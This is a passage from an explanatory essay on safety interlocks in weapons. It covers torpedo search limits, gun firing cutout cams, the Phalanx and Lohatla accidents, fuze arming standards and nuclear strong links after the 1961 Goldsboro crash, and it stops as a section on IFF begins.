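On 1 July 1945, two Japanese escorts chased USS *Haddo* off Korea. She dived in water only 80 feet deep, so if a submarine needed to be at 150 feet to be safe from its own torpedoes, she could not get there. Her crew released two Mark 27s and hoped that neither would turn back. One sank a frigate, and the other escort broke off to rescue survivors. The crew probably accepted the risk because the escorts were the greater danger.

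*A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* records 106 Mark 27s fired and 33 hits, which sank 24 ships and damaged nine. Gillette counts only seven shots by submarines and attributes the rest to other platforms. However, those seven are the ones described in Clay Blair's *Silent Victory*, and the torpedo was built for submarine tubes, so the larger total probably includes patrols that Blair did not cover. The Mark 27 ran at only about 12 knots, and Gillette says early models appeared useless against targets moving faster than 8.5 knots.

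### Running straight before searching

A torpedo can also get clear of its own submarine before it starts to home. The Mark 28, a full-sized American torpedo, held a preset course by gyroscope for its first 1,000 yards, and only then did its homing system switch on. At its speed of 20 knots, or about 11.25 yards per second, that gave the submarine

1,000 / 11.25 ≈ 89 seconds

to move off or go quiet. Unlike a floor, a straight run also helps a submarine in shallow water. But it depends on the run really being straight. If the gyroscope fails and the torpedo circles, it may begin its search close to the submarine, which is why designers also fitted some homing torpedoes with anti-circular-run devices. Even a perfect straight run only delays the danger, because afterwards the torpedo will home on any propeller it can detect, including the one it left behind.

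Submarines fired only about 14 Mark 28s during the war and scored four hits. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* attributes this partly to poor training and to crews who assumed that homing would correct any error in aim. The straight run made that assumption especially damaging, because a badly aimed torpedo went 1,000 yards in the wrong direction before it began to search.

Germany's T5, which entered service in September 1943 as a weapon against convoy escorts, depended even more on its straight run. German submarines often attacked from the surface at night, so no ceiling or floor could separate the submarine from its target. The T5 ran straight for about 400 metres before it began to home, which took only about 32 seconds at 24 knots. Standing orders therefore told crews to dive to around 60 metres after firing and stay quiet. The torpedo steered only left and right at a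 shallow set depth, so a submarine that had gone deep enough was safely underneath it. Crews had to follow a procedure to get the separation that the Mark 27's floor switch provided automatically.

Some U-boats may have failed to get clear of their own torpedoes. Historians usually name U-377 and U-972, which both disappeared in the Atlantic in the winter of 1943–44. The case for a self-inflicted loss is that the T5 was new, the danger was real enough for the navy to issue orders about it, and investigators after the war could not at first match either disappearance to an Allied attack. But neither boat left a survivor who could describe what happened, and some historians now attribute the loss of U-377 to depth charges from British warships. U-972 may still have been sunk by its own torpedo, but the evidence is much weaker than for *Tang*, whose crew watched the torpedo come back.

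### Setting the limits by hand

After the war, the American Mark 35 combined all of these limits. The settings listed by NavWeaps include the course and distance of the run before searching, a search ceiling and floor, and whether to circle left or right. The ship's fire-control system sent the final settings through a cable that was cut as the torpedo left the tube. Unlike the fixed switches of the Mark 24 and Mark 27, these settings let a crew fit the search area to the positions of friendly ships, but the crew could also get them wrong.

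Even a correctly set torpedo could not identify its target. In the history on NavWeaps, the engineer James Shannon recalls an exercise in which the destroyer USS *Sarsfield* fired a Mark 35 at the submarine USS *Manta*. The torpedo ran out to the search area, began to circle, attacked and made a solid hit that both crews heard on sonar, but it had not hit *Manta*. The review board declared the run invalid. Rumour had it that another submarine had been spying on the exercise, but whatever the torpedo hit, its operators had not known it was there.

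A safeguard that depends on memory can fail, as the Mark 35's second safety switch did. Destroyer crews kept forgetting to set it, so the designers removed it. Shannon explains that the problem had not shown up in the Navy's earlier trials because experienced technicians had loaded the torpedoes. The switch was there to prevent the battery from starting by accident and had nothing to do with protecting friendly ships. Removing it probably made the torpedo only slightly less safe, because the battery also needed water to produce power, and the torpedo scooped that up when it was launched. The need for water guarded against much of the same danger without anyone having to remember anything.

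### The missiles that hit USS *Worden*

Anti-radar missiles have the same weakness as homing torpedoes, because they steer towards radio signals that friendly radars also produce. In April 1972, American aircraft were using one such missile, the Shrike, against radar sites in North Vietnam. Two Shrikes instead homed on the American warship USS *Worden* in the Gulf of Tonkin. They exploded close to the ship and riddled it with fragments, killing one sailor and wounding several others.

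*Worden* was at sea and the intended targets were on land, so a simple boundary could have separated them. But the Shrike could not measure which side of the coastline it was on. The Mark 24 needed only a pressure gauge to detect when it was too close to the surface, whereas a missile needed to measure its position on a map, and in 1972 no cheap instrument small enough to fit inside it could do that. Satellite navigation later made it possible. Crews can now program newer versions of HARM, one of the Shrike's American successors, with zones that the missile must not strike, even if a radar there is transmitting.

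## How do guns avoid hitting the ship or aircraft that carries them?

Keeping a gun from hitting its own ship is easier than keeping a missile from hitting a friendly one, because the ship's mast and funnel stay in the same place relative to the gun. An aircraft's propeller moves, but in a regular cycle. Designers can therefore work out beforehand which shots would do damage and shape a cam, a piece of metal that pushes a lever as it turns, to prevent them.

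### Firing through a propeller

Fighter pilots in the First World War wanted a machine gun that fired straight ahead, so that they could aim by pointing the whole aircraft. On most single-engined fighters, the propeller was in the way. In the spring of 1915, the French pilot Roland Garros flew with steel wedges on his propeller blades to deflect bullets that hit them. That summer, Anthony Fokker's company in Germany fitted its Eindecker fighter with a better solution, a synchronisation gear that timed each shot to miss the blades.

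The engine turned a cam in step with the propeller. When the pilot pressed the firing button, a rod came into contact with the cam, and each time the raised part of the cam came round, the rod pushed the gun's trigger. The mechanics set the cam so that this happened only when the bullet would pass between two blades. The gear triggered every shot, although people often call it an "interrupter gear", as if it held back a gun that was otherwise firing freely. If the rod broke, the gun stopped, so the gear was fail-safe against that fault. But a cam that had slipped out of position would still fire the gun at the wrong moment.

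For example, a propeller turning at 1,200 revolutions a minute takes only 50 milliseconds to turn once, while a gun that can fire 500 rounds a minute needs 120 milliseconds between shots. If the cam offers one chance to fire per revolution, the gun is not ready at 50 or 100 milliseconds and has to wait until 150, which reduces its rate of fire to 400 rounds a minute.

The same propeller turns 7.2 degrees every millisecond. If it has two blades and a normal bullet passes midway between them, the centre of the next blade arrives

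90 / 7.2 = 12.5 milliseconds

later. A cartridge that was slow to ignite could delay the bullet long enough to put it through the blade, even with the gear in perfect order. The gear responded to the propeller's position when the trigger moved, but what mattered was its position when the bullet arrived. Air forces reduced the problem by reserving specially selected ammunition for synchronised guns.

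The gear also failed. Max Immelmann, one of the first Eindecker aces, twice shot away parts of his own propeller while testing installations with two or three guns, and landed safely both times. The cause of his death in combat in June 1916 remains unsettled. Some Germans blamed the same fault, while the British credited the crew of one of their two-seaters.

### Cams in the shape of a ship

A warship's gun turns and tilts, so its interlock has to account for both angles. *Firing Equipment (General)*, a US Navy training text, describes the usual solution, a firing cutout. As the gun turns left or right, it rotates a cam, and as the barrel rises or falls, it moves a follower across the cam's face. Each combination of bearing and elevation puts the follower at a different point on the cam. The firing circuit stays closed and the gun can fire unless the follower is on a raised part of the cam,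 which lifts the follower and opens the circuit.

Suppose a gun stands on the foredeck, with bearings measured clockwise from the bow. The bridge behind it fills the bearings from 150 to 210 degrees and reaches 35 degrees above the horizontal. With a margin of 5 degrees all round, the cam blocks firing whenever

145 ≤ bearing ≤ 215 and elevation ≤ 40.

At a bearing of 180 degrees, the gun can fire over the bridge at an aircraft high astern if the barrel is elevated to 60 degrees, but it can't fire at an elevation of 20 degrees. If it follows a low-flying aircraft round the stern at 10 degrees a second, it stops firing for seven seconds and then resumes. The barrel keeps following the aircraft during the pause because a cutout only blocks firing. Separate mechanical stops limit how far the mount can move.

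Real ships have more complicated outlines, so sailors had to trace them. The second volume of the textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* explains one method for a 5-inch gun. The crew put a sighting device in the barrel, swung the gun round and recorded the lowest safe elevation at one bearing after another. They plotted the results, transferred the curve to a blank cam and sent the cam to the dockyard for machining. Each gun in a twin mount needed its own cam, since the two barrels cleared an obstruction at slightly different angles. For 20-millimetre guns, the crew had to plot the curve with the nearby ammunition lockers open, because they would probably be open in battle.

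The margins also had to allow for delay. Guns of 5 inches and above needed a clearance of only one bore-width between the line of the barrel and the fixed structure. The 40-millimetre guns needed 8 degrees, because they went on firing briefly after the cutout had acted. A mount turning at 25 degrees a second would cross that margin in

8 / 25 = 0.32 seconds,

which is about long enough for each barrel to get off one more round.

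The textbook describes a 5-inch mount in which the cam and plunger moved according to the gun's "train order" and "elevation order", whereas *Firing Equipment (General)* describes inputs from the gun's actual position. If that wording is exact, the second arrangement is safer, because a barrel can lag behind its orders or fail to reach the ordered position, and a cutout that follows only the orders would not detect this.

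*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* refers to "numerous casualties" from ships firing into their own superstructures, and blames all of them on negligence by the crews, who had cut the cams wrongly, misaligned them or neglected the mechanism. This seems a little harsh, because a safeguard that depends on a separately traced cam for every gun and regular maintenance will sometimes fail in a large fleet. The Navy later had a central laboratory calculate the clearances by computer and make the cams.

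To test a finished cam, sailors connected a voltmeter to the firing circuit of the unloaded gun and swung the barrel in and out of the danger zone. The voltage had to drop to zero inside the zone. If it didn't, the textbook listed a bad switch, a short-circuited plug or faulty insulation as possible causes. A broken wire in this circuit only stops the gun from firing, so the cutout is fail-safe against that fault. It is not fail-safe against a short circuit, which can carry current past the open switch, much as the welded connector did in the microwave oven.

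On most guns of 6 inches and above, the cams cut off electrical firing but not percussion firing, the mechanical alternative. For percussion firing, the crew had only a warning light, which came on when the barrel entered a danger zone and meant they should not fire.

Aircraft designers used the same principle for gun turrets in the Second World War. In the British Boulton Paul turret, fitted to the Defiant fighter and some Halifax bombers, electrical contacts moved over a surface with insulated patches that matched parts of the aircraft such as the tail. When the guns pointed at one of those parts, a contact reached an insulated patch and cut the current the guns needed to fire. Dirt on a contact could also stop the guns, but it would not make them fire at the tail.

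### Other ships, other aircraft

Even on its own ship, a cutout protects only fixed objects. The Navy's rules assumed that the crew had removed the handrails, stowed the boats and moved anything else that could be moved. The cams did not protect people standing within the gun's blast. They also did not protect rigging and aerials, because blocking every line of fire that crossed a rope would have left too little sky to shoot at. Crews were to arrange peacetime target practice to miss the rigging, but in wartime, according to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, "these hazards must be accepted".

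Protecting other ships is harder, because a cam can't be cut to match their outlines. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate USS *Jarrett* was helping to protect the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. *Jarrett* carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun designed as a last defence against missiles. Once a crew sets it to automatic, it can find, track and fire at a target without further orders.

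The accident happened during a false alarm that afternoon, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* explains. The crew of the British destroyer HMS *Exeter* noticed smoke ashore, where Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and warned that a missile was probably on its way. *Missouri* fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that serves as a decoy, and it came down between the two American ships. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already on automatic, locked on to the chaff and opened fire, and some of the rounds hit *Missouri*. The Navy described the damage as superficial. Retellings often place the accident early that morning, during a real Iraqi missile attack in which another British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot down a missile heading for *Missouri*.

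*Jarrett*'s gun was not pointing at any part of *Jarrett*, so a working cutout would have let it fire. Mistaking chaff for a missile was an identity fault, but better identification would have solved only part of the problem. If a real missile had flown through the same gap, the gun would still have been pointing towards *Missouri*. Preventing that would have required a no-fire sector that moved with the battleship, based on constantly updated information about its position. Such a sector would also have stopped *Jarrett* from shooting at a missile in front of *Missouri*.

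Taking the gun off automatic would have prevented the accident, but someone would then have had very little time to look at a screen and decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

Five years later, a Phalanx brought down an aircraft. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The Phalanx fired on the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected, and *Yugiri* rescued them. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, that separation amounted to

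2.5 miles / 391 miles per hour ≈ 23 seconds.

According to the usual account of the investigation, a gunnery officer ordered the Phalanx to fire before the Intruder had left the area in which the gun could engage it. If so, the aircraft's safety depended on a person choosing the right moment in less than half a minute. The tow line kept the aircraft and the target apart, but nothing in the gun required it to wait until the aircraft had passed. Because this was a planned exercise with a known flight path, a temporary limit on the gun's bearing might have helped, though it could not have done so in the confusion off Kuwait.

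An aircraft can even fly into its own shells after they have cleared it. On 21 September 1956, Tom Attridge, a test pilot for the American manufacturer Grumman, fired the cannon of an F11F Tiger during a shallow supersonic dive off Long Island. He then steepened the dive and flew into the shells, which damaged the windscreen and engine. He crashed short of the runway and survived with injuries.

The shells had left the gun much faster than the aircraft was flying, but air resistance slowed them while the engine kept the Tiger moving. Retellings usually put the gap between firing and impact at about 11 seconds. If the Tiger averaged 390 metres a second, it travelled

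390 × 11 ≈ 4,300 metres

in that time. The shells probably started at around 1,400 metres a second through the air, yet they too had covered only about 4,300 metres when the aircraft met them. Gravity had bent their path downwards, and the steeper dive brought the Tiger down to meet it. The Tiger's guns were fixed and pointed away from the aircraft, so a cutout had nothing to block. As with *Tang*'s torpedo, the danger arose only after the weapon had left. The practical remedy was for pilots to turn or climb away after firing.

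### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers from its own regiment during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Within days, coverage was presenting the gun as a robot. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that swung through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer tried to shut it down but couldn't because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. A post on the blog MountainRunner was titled *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*.

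The official account, in defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), differs on most of these points. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing targets on the ground. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a single burst of 15 to 20 shots along the row. Fifteen other soldiers were injured.

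The reported timings are inconsistent. Lekota's statement puts the burst at under a second, and *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives one-eighth of a second. But one barrel firing 550 rounds a minute would take roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shots. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives two seconds but only eight shells. The exact number of shots is uncertain, but every count based on the minister's account is far below the hundreds reported in the first newspaper story.

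A military board of inquiry concluded that the cause was mechanical. The minister, Lekota, announced that the connection between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the mount had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. All eight guns at Lohatla had fired 500 to 800 rounds each two days earlier without trouble, so ordinary use had not exposed the weakness. The board recommended redesigning the guns and testing them again before the army accepted them back.

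According to Engelbrecht, the board and a separate police investigation both ruled out software and human negligence. Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, was therefore right to call it "not a robot gone out of control", in a comment quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). But his theory that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret did not match the board's findings.

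The announced findings did not mention the traverse limits, which should have mattered most once the mount began to swing. Richard Young, the head of a South African defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have kept the gun within a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it reached the edge. Young was sure there had been negligence, but he was an outside expert and the board had concluded the opposite. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition MP, later raised the same issue, pointing out that besides the pin that broke, the gun had fixed pins to limit its firing area. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records his demand that the government publish the full inquiry report, which was complete but still secret under Lekota's successor. The claim that the end-stops were missing is plausible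 but unconfirmed.

The choice of mode further weakens the robot story. The gun killed people in the less automated of its two modes, in which the crew relied on a clamp. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrels within preset boundaries.

A firing cutout that followed the mount's actual bearing might have saved them, whichever part had broken. If it had allowed firing only within 15 degrees of the targets, it would have blocked firing 75 degrees before the barrel pointed along the row. The cutout would have needed to block manual firing as well as electrical firing, which the cams on the Navy's big turrets did not do. Somebody would also have had to set new limits for each exercise, because the soldiers beside a towed gun, unlike a ship's bridge, may be in a different place each time.

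## How do fuzes and nuclear weapons stay safe until they are meant to work?

A firing cutout controls when a gun may fire, but the gun's shells also have to stay harmless through years of storage and rough handling. The fuze does that job. The US military's fuze handbook, EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994), says a fuze must keep the munition safe, arm it after sensing that it is really in use and a safe distance away, and set it off at the right place or time.

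### Two locks that open for different reasons

Most fuzes up to the First World War relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, Army fuze engineer Redington (2024) credits Second World War designs with the requirement that a fuze sense two independent conditions before it arms.

This is now the central rule of MIL-STD-1316, the US safety standard for fuzes. The current edition, F, dates from 2017, and SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) lists it as validated in February 2023. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. Different physical stimuli must release them, and at least one stimulus must arise only after launch begins. Army reviewers don't count velocity and acceleration as different stimuli, since a shell cannot gain speed without accelerating.

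Most fuzes also have a physical barrier in the explosive chain from detonator to booster to main charge, like the torpedo exploder's steel safety chamber. Until the fuze arms, the detonator sits out of line with the booster or behind a piece of metal.

A typical mechanical fuze on a 155-millimetre artillery shell shows how these parts work together. The detonator sits in a small rotor, turned away from the booster. A spring-loaded pin and a pair of sliding locks hold the rotor in place. Suppose the shell leaves a six-metre barrel at 680 metres a second, and the barrel's spiral grooves turn it once every 3.1 metres. Its average acceleration in the barrel is

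680² / (2 × 6) ≈ 38,500 metres per second squared,

or about 3,900 times gravity, for 18 milliseconds. The pin is too heavy for its spring to hold against this, so it slides back and frees one side of the rotor. The shell is also spinning by now, at

680 / 3.1 ≈ 219 turns a second,

which throws the sliding locks outwards. The rotor is deliberately off-balance, so the spin makes it turn, but a gear train like the one in a clock slows it down. If the gears allow the detonator to line up after 25 turns of the shell, the fuze arms about 78 metres from the gun. A slower shell also turns once every 3.1 metres, so it arms at roughly the same distance.

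If a shell falls off a truck, the impact may briefly jolt the pin back, but the spring returns it, and the sliding locks stay shut because the shell isn't spinning. A shell that rolls down a ramp spins too slowly to open the locks and doesn't accelerate hard enough to move the pin. Bombs and missiles that don't spin need other stimuli, such as airflow turning a small vane or the sustained thrust of a rocket motor.

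### How often may a fuze fail?

The standard sets separate limits for arming too early and for exploding too early. Redington gives these figures for launched munitions:

| Phase | Highest acceptable chance of arming | Highest acceptable chance of exploding |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

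The limits on arming loosen as the launch proceeds, probably because the locks have to open at some point and the remaining danger lasts only a fraction of a second. A fuze that arms early doesn't necessarily explode early, since something still has to set off the detonator.

To show that a design meets these limits, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent failures with probabilities A and B, its probability is A × B. Two locks that each fail once in a thousand times would therefore both fail once in a million times, provided that no single fault can open both. If either failure is enough to cause the accident, the probability is A + B − A × B.

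Software gets no credit in this calculation. Redington reports that guidance from the Army's fuze safety board puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent. An engineer can then ignore everything inside the program and check whether the remaining parts are good enough by themselves. For a fuze with a software trigger and two mechanical locks, the sum becomes

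1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,

so the design passes even if the software always gives the wrong answer.

Some modern fuzes have no moving barrier. Newer initiators, the parts that start the explosion, have made it optional, according to the foreword to edition E, reproduced by Integrated Publishing. These initiators contain only insensitive explosive and need a large, very fast electrical pulse, so designers can keep them safe by withholding the energy. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), by the chairman of the Army's fuze safety board, sets out the rules planned for such fuzes in the new edition. At least three switches must interrupt the energy supply, and at least one must be dynamic, meaning that it passes energy only while something keeps switching it on and off. A short circuit can defeat an ordinary switch by bridging it, as happened in the microwave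 oven, but a dynamic switch stuck in either position passes no energy.

Under Janow's list, the parts that control arming must also do nothing else and work separately from the munition's other processes, to keep the rest of the weapon from affecting arming. If that is technically impossible, any shared component or software counts as part of the fuze and must meet the same standard. Designers should also prefer energy generated by the launch to energy stored beforehand, because a fuze without power is unlikely to malfunction in the warehouse.

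### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president authorises their use and never otherwise. The conflict between these two requirements slowed safety work for decades. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, wanted to put sensors on missile warheads, but the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

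The nuclear core of the earliest bombs was a separate capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use, often in flight. Without its capsule, a bomb could burn or its conventional explosive could go off, but it couldn't produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside the weapon, so safety came to depend on switches. Sealed weapons were quicker to use, easier to maintain and suitable for missiles, which have no crew to insert a capsule in flight.

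A typical arm/safe switch had a small electric motor or solenoid that moved it when 28 volts arrived from the aircraft. The voltage was meant to arrive only when the crew chose to arm the bomb, but Weaver notes that loose wires or short circuits could also supply it, and that crew members sometimes bumped the control or played with it when bored.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak in its wing broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two 3.8-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. Pins were supposed to stop each bomb from starting its arming sequence unless the crew pulled them out with a lanyard from the cockpit. The pins came out only horizontally, so a simple fall would not have removed them. But as the aircraft came apart, the bomb bay twisted enough to pull the pin from one bomb, according to a 1987 review by Sandia's R. N. Brodie, quoted in *The final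 switch* (Wellerstein, 2013).

That bomb then did almost everything it would have done in an attack. As it dropped away, rods slid out of it and started a generator, which turned on a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. The parachute opened, and a pressure switch registered the loss of height. When the timer ran out, the high-voltage battery came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in its nose closed, which should have fired it. It didn't explode, because the arm/safe switch was still set to "safe".

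The other bomb also began its arming sequence, but its parachute failed. It struck the ground after 12 to 15 seconds, before the timer turned on the high-voltage battery. When searchers dug out its arm/safe switch, the indicator pointed to "armed". A Sandia report from February 1961, summarised in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), found that the impact had turned the indicator but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

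People still disagree about how close the first bomb came to detonating. Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have moved the switch to "arm".

Maggelet (2013), who co-wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents, answers that the bomb was not at all close to a nuclear explosion. Crew members in two separate positions had to complete at least 19 checklist steps before they could arm and drop it. Maggelet also counts two more safety switches that kept current from reaching the bomb's firing unit.

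The checklist is less reassuring than it sounds, because 28 volts on the right wire was enough to operate the arm/safe switch, and a short circuit could supply that without anyone completing the checklist. The extra switches are stronger evidence of safety, but at least one was not independent. It received its operating current through the arm/safe switch, so it stayed open only because the arm/safe switch was open.

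Maggelet acknowledges about three dozen incidents in which electrical faults or crew errors moved such switches towards "arm", and correctly stresses that none of those weapons had a charged firing unit. But in those incidents the rest of the sequence had not run. At Goldsboro it had, and Brodie's review concluded that the first bomb would have exploded if its switch had already moved by accident. Jones was therefore probably right that the first bomb had little protection left, and Maggelet is right that the second was never close to exploding. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the short circuit was.

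The sensors in the first bomb correctly detected that it had left an aircraft and was falling. Donnell (2011), another Sandia engineer, explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accidental drop and a deliberate one expose a bomb to essentially the same environment. More sensors of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

### One in a billion, and one in a million

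In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. It must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or one in a million per accident or exposure in "abnormal environments", such as fires, crashes and lightning.

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces Walske's wording, under which both limits apply only before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which must arrive before final arming can begin. The limits cover malfunctioning components and assume that the weapon receives no signals except specified ones, such as those used for monitoring. They don't cover a mistaken order or a deliberate unauthorised launch. The limit of one in a million applies once an accident has happened, so it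 doesn't limit how often bombers crash.

For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that only just met the first limit, the chance of even one accidental detonation in normal conditions would be about

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

over all their lifetimes. This was much stricter than some earlier thinking. Weaver describes a Pentagon study which assumed that the public would tolerate accidental explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

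No laboratory can demonstrate such low failure rates by testing alone. If a part passes n tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million parts, many of which the test would destroy. Showing one in a thousand takes about 3,000, which is still a lot but more practical. Sandia therefore combines several subsystems and multiplies their failure rates. According to Donnell, a weapon needs at least three subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, and Weaver warns that this gets harder to ensure as a design becomes more complex.

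The engineers also needed parts that behaved predictably in an accident, and the existing ones did not. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and Pentagon officials. Fire could make wires from opposite sides of a warhead touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. Designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit would disable the weapon, but some short circuits caused more dangerous faults.

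### Strong links and unique signals

The design Sandia developed in response encloses the parts essential for a nuclear explosion in a metal barrier that keeps stray electricity out. Arming signals must pass through a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that stays open in an accident and closes only when it receives a particular pattern, called the unique signal.

Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the pattern to a maze in which nobody can turn back. Their example has 24 events, each either type A or type B. The two types might be long and short electrical pulses, or pushes and pulls on a cable. Each correct event moves the switch forward one step, but a single wrong event locks it in the safe position. Without this lock, a faulty wire that kept sending pulses could eventually produce the right sequence by chance.

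If A and B were equally likely and each event was independent, any given pattern would have a chance of

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 1 in 17 million.

But accidents are not fair coins. Suppose the pattern were 23 As followed by one B, and damaged equipment happened to produce an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of opening the switch would then be

(23/24)²³ × 1/24 ≈ 1 in 64.

A pattern with equal numbers of A and B avoids this weakness, because any bias towards one of them makes the correct sequence less likely. But a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce A, B, A, B, and if the pattern simply alternated, the wire would produce the correct sequence every time. Spray and Cooper therefore also balance the pairs, so that A and B are each followed by A about as often as by B. They caution that the calculated figures are useful for comparing patterns but don't measure the real risk, which more complicated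 regularities could increase.

The pattern is meant to prevent accidents, so it is usually not secret. Other devices, with secret codes, guard against people who shouldn't have the weapon. Nothing in the weapon should store the whole pattern before the crew deliberately supplies it. If a computer held it in memory, one fault could send all 24 correct events together. Without a stored copy, the cables and electronics between the cockpit and the strong link can fail in almost any way and are still unlikely to produce the pattern, so engineers don't have to prove that every wire in the aircraft is safe.

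### A real flight, and a part that fails first

The unique signal shows that somebody intended to arm the weapon. In Sandia's usual arrangement, a second strong link requires a different pattern, which a sensor releases after detecting the right flight path. Missile warheads can use the acceleration of the launch, which Walske treated in his letter as the pre-arm signal itself. A 2013 Sandia Lab News article on the 1,000th strong link built for the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead, shows engineers inspecting launch accelerometer hardware.

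The flight sensor gives stronger evidence that a weapon is being used as intended in a missile than in a bomb. A warhead in a burning silo may suffer a violent shock, but it is unlikely to accelerate steadily for as long as it would in a launch. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft, however, goes through much of what it would in a normal drop. Bomb safety therefore has to depend more on the signal of human intent.

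A hot enough fire will melt even a strong link, so the weapon also contains a weak link. This is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it is built to fail permanently at a temperature well below the one that would destroy the strong link or the barrier. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the steel around it. By the time stray electricity can get in, the weak link has failed and the weapon can no longer detonate. The two parts must also sit where a fire will heat them similarly, so that the weak link fails first.

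Weak links ease the conflict between "always" and "never". The military needs a bomb to work after years in storage, but not after an hour in burning jet fuel. Sandia defines an abnormal environment as one where the weapon must stay safe but no longer has to be fully reliable. A part that ruins the weapon in a fire therefore takes away little the military needs, as long as the part never fails in ordinary service.

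We can't tell from the safety record how much these designs have helped. None of the 32 officially recognised American nuclear weapon accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but some of them happened before strong links were common. As late as 1990, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the full set of protections. The better evidence is that engineers can explain why the newer parts should stay safe in a fire or a crash, even one that nobody predicted.

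### A proper launch at the wrong target

The enabling signal should come from an event that neither an accident nor a software fault can imitate. A bug can make a computer report that a shell is spinning at 219 turns a second, but it can't make the shell spin. Goldsboro showed that a physical event isn't enough if accidents can also produce it, since a bomb falls whether its crew releases it or its aircraft breaks up. The designer therefore has to ask what else could cause the signal.

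These safeguards check that a weapon was launched properly, but not that its target is the right one. The failure limits for conventional fuzes apply only until the munition is a safe distance from its launcher, whatever it is heading for. A nuclear strong link also closes whenever a crew enters the correct pattern, even if the crew is responding to a false warning.

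## Can an electronic identification signal serve as an interlock?

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system of coded radio queries and automatic replies that dates from the Second World War. It is the main device for keeping aircraft, ships and missile batteries from firing at friends. A valid reply can block a launch, but whether IFF can be trusted as an interlock depends mostly on what happens when no reply arrives.

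### From question to label

A ship's radar detects an aircraft as an echo, which gives its position but not its owner. To help identify the aircraft, the ship points a second antenna, the interrogator, at it and transmits a question at 1,030 megahertz. A transponder on the aircraft automatically decodes the question, computes the reply and transmits it at 1,090 megahertz.

The ship then has to work out which echo the reply belongs to. The antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the delay gives the range. In the simpler modes, the transponder always waits three microseconds before answering, so

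range = speed of light × (delay − 3 microseconds) / 2.

If the reply arrives 203 microseconds after the question, the aircraft is 30 kilometres away. The ship's computer looks for a radar track at that range and bearing and labels it a friend.

This last step can go wrong even if every radio is working. A beam two degrees wide covers about a kilometre at that distance, so a reply from one aircraft can be attached to its neighbour. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* linked a military reply to an airliner. The label is also attached to the radar track rather than the aircraft, so if the radar loses the aircraft and picks it up again a minute later, the new track may start without a label.

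### Open and encrypted modes

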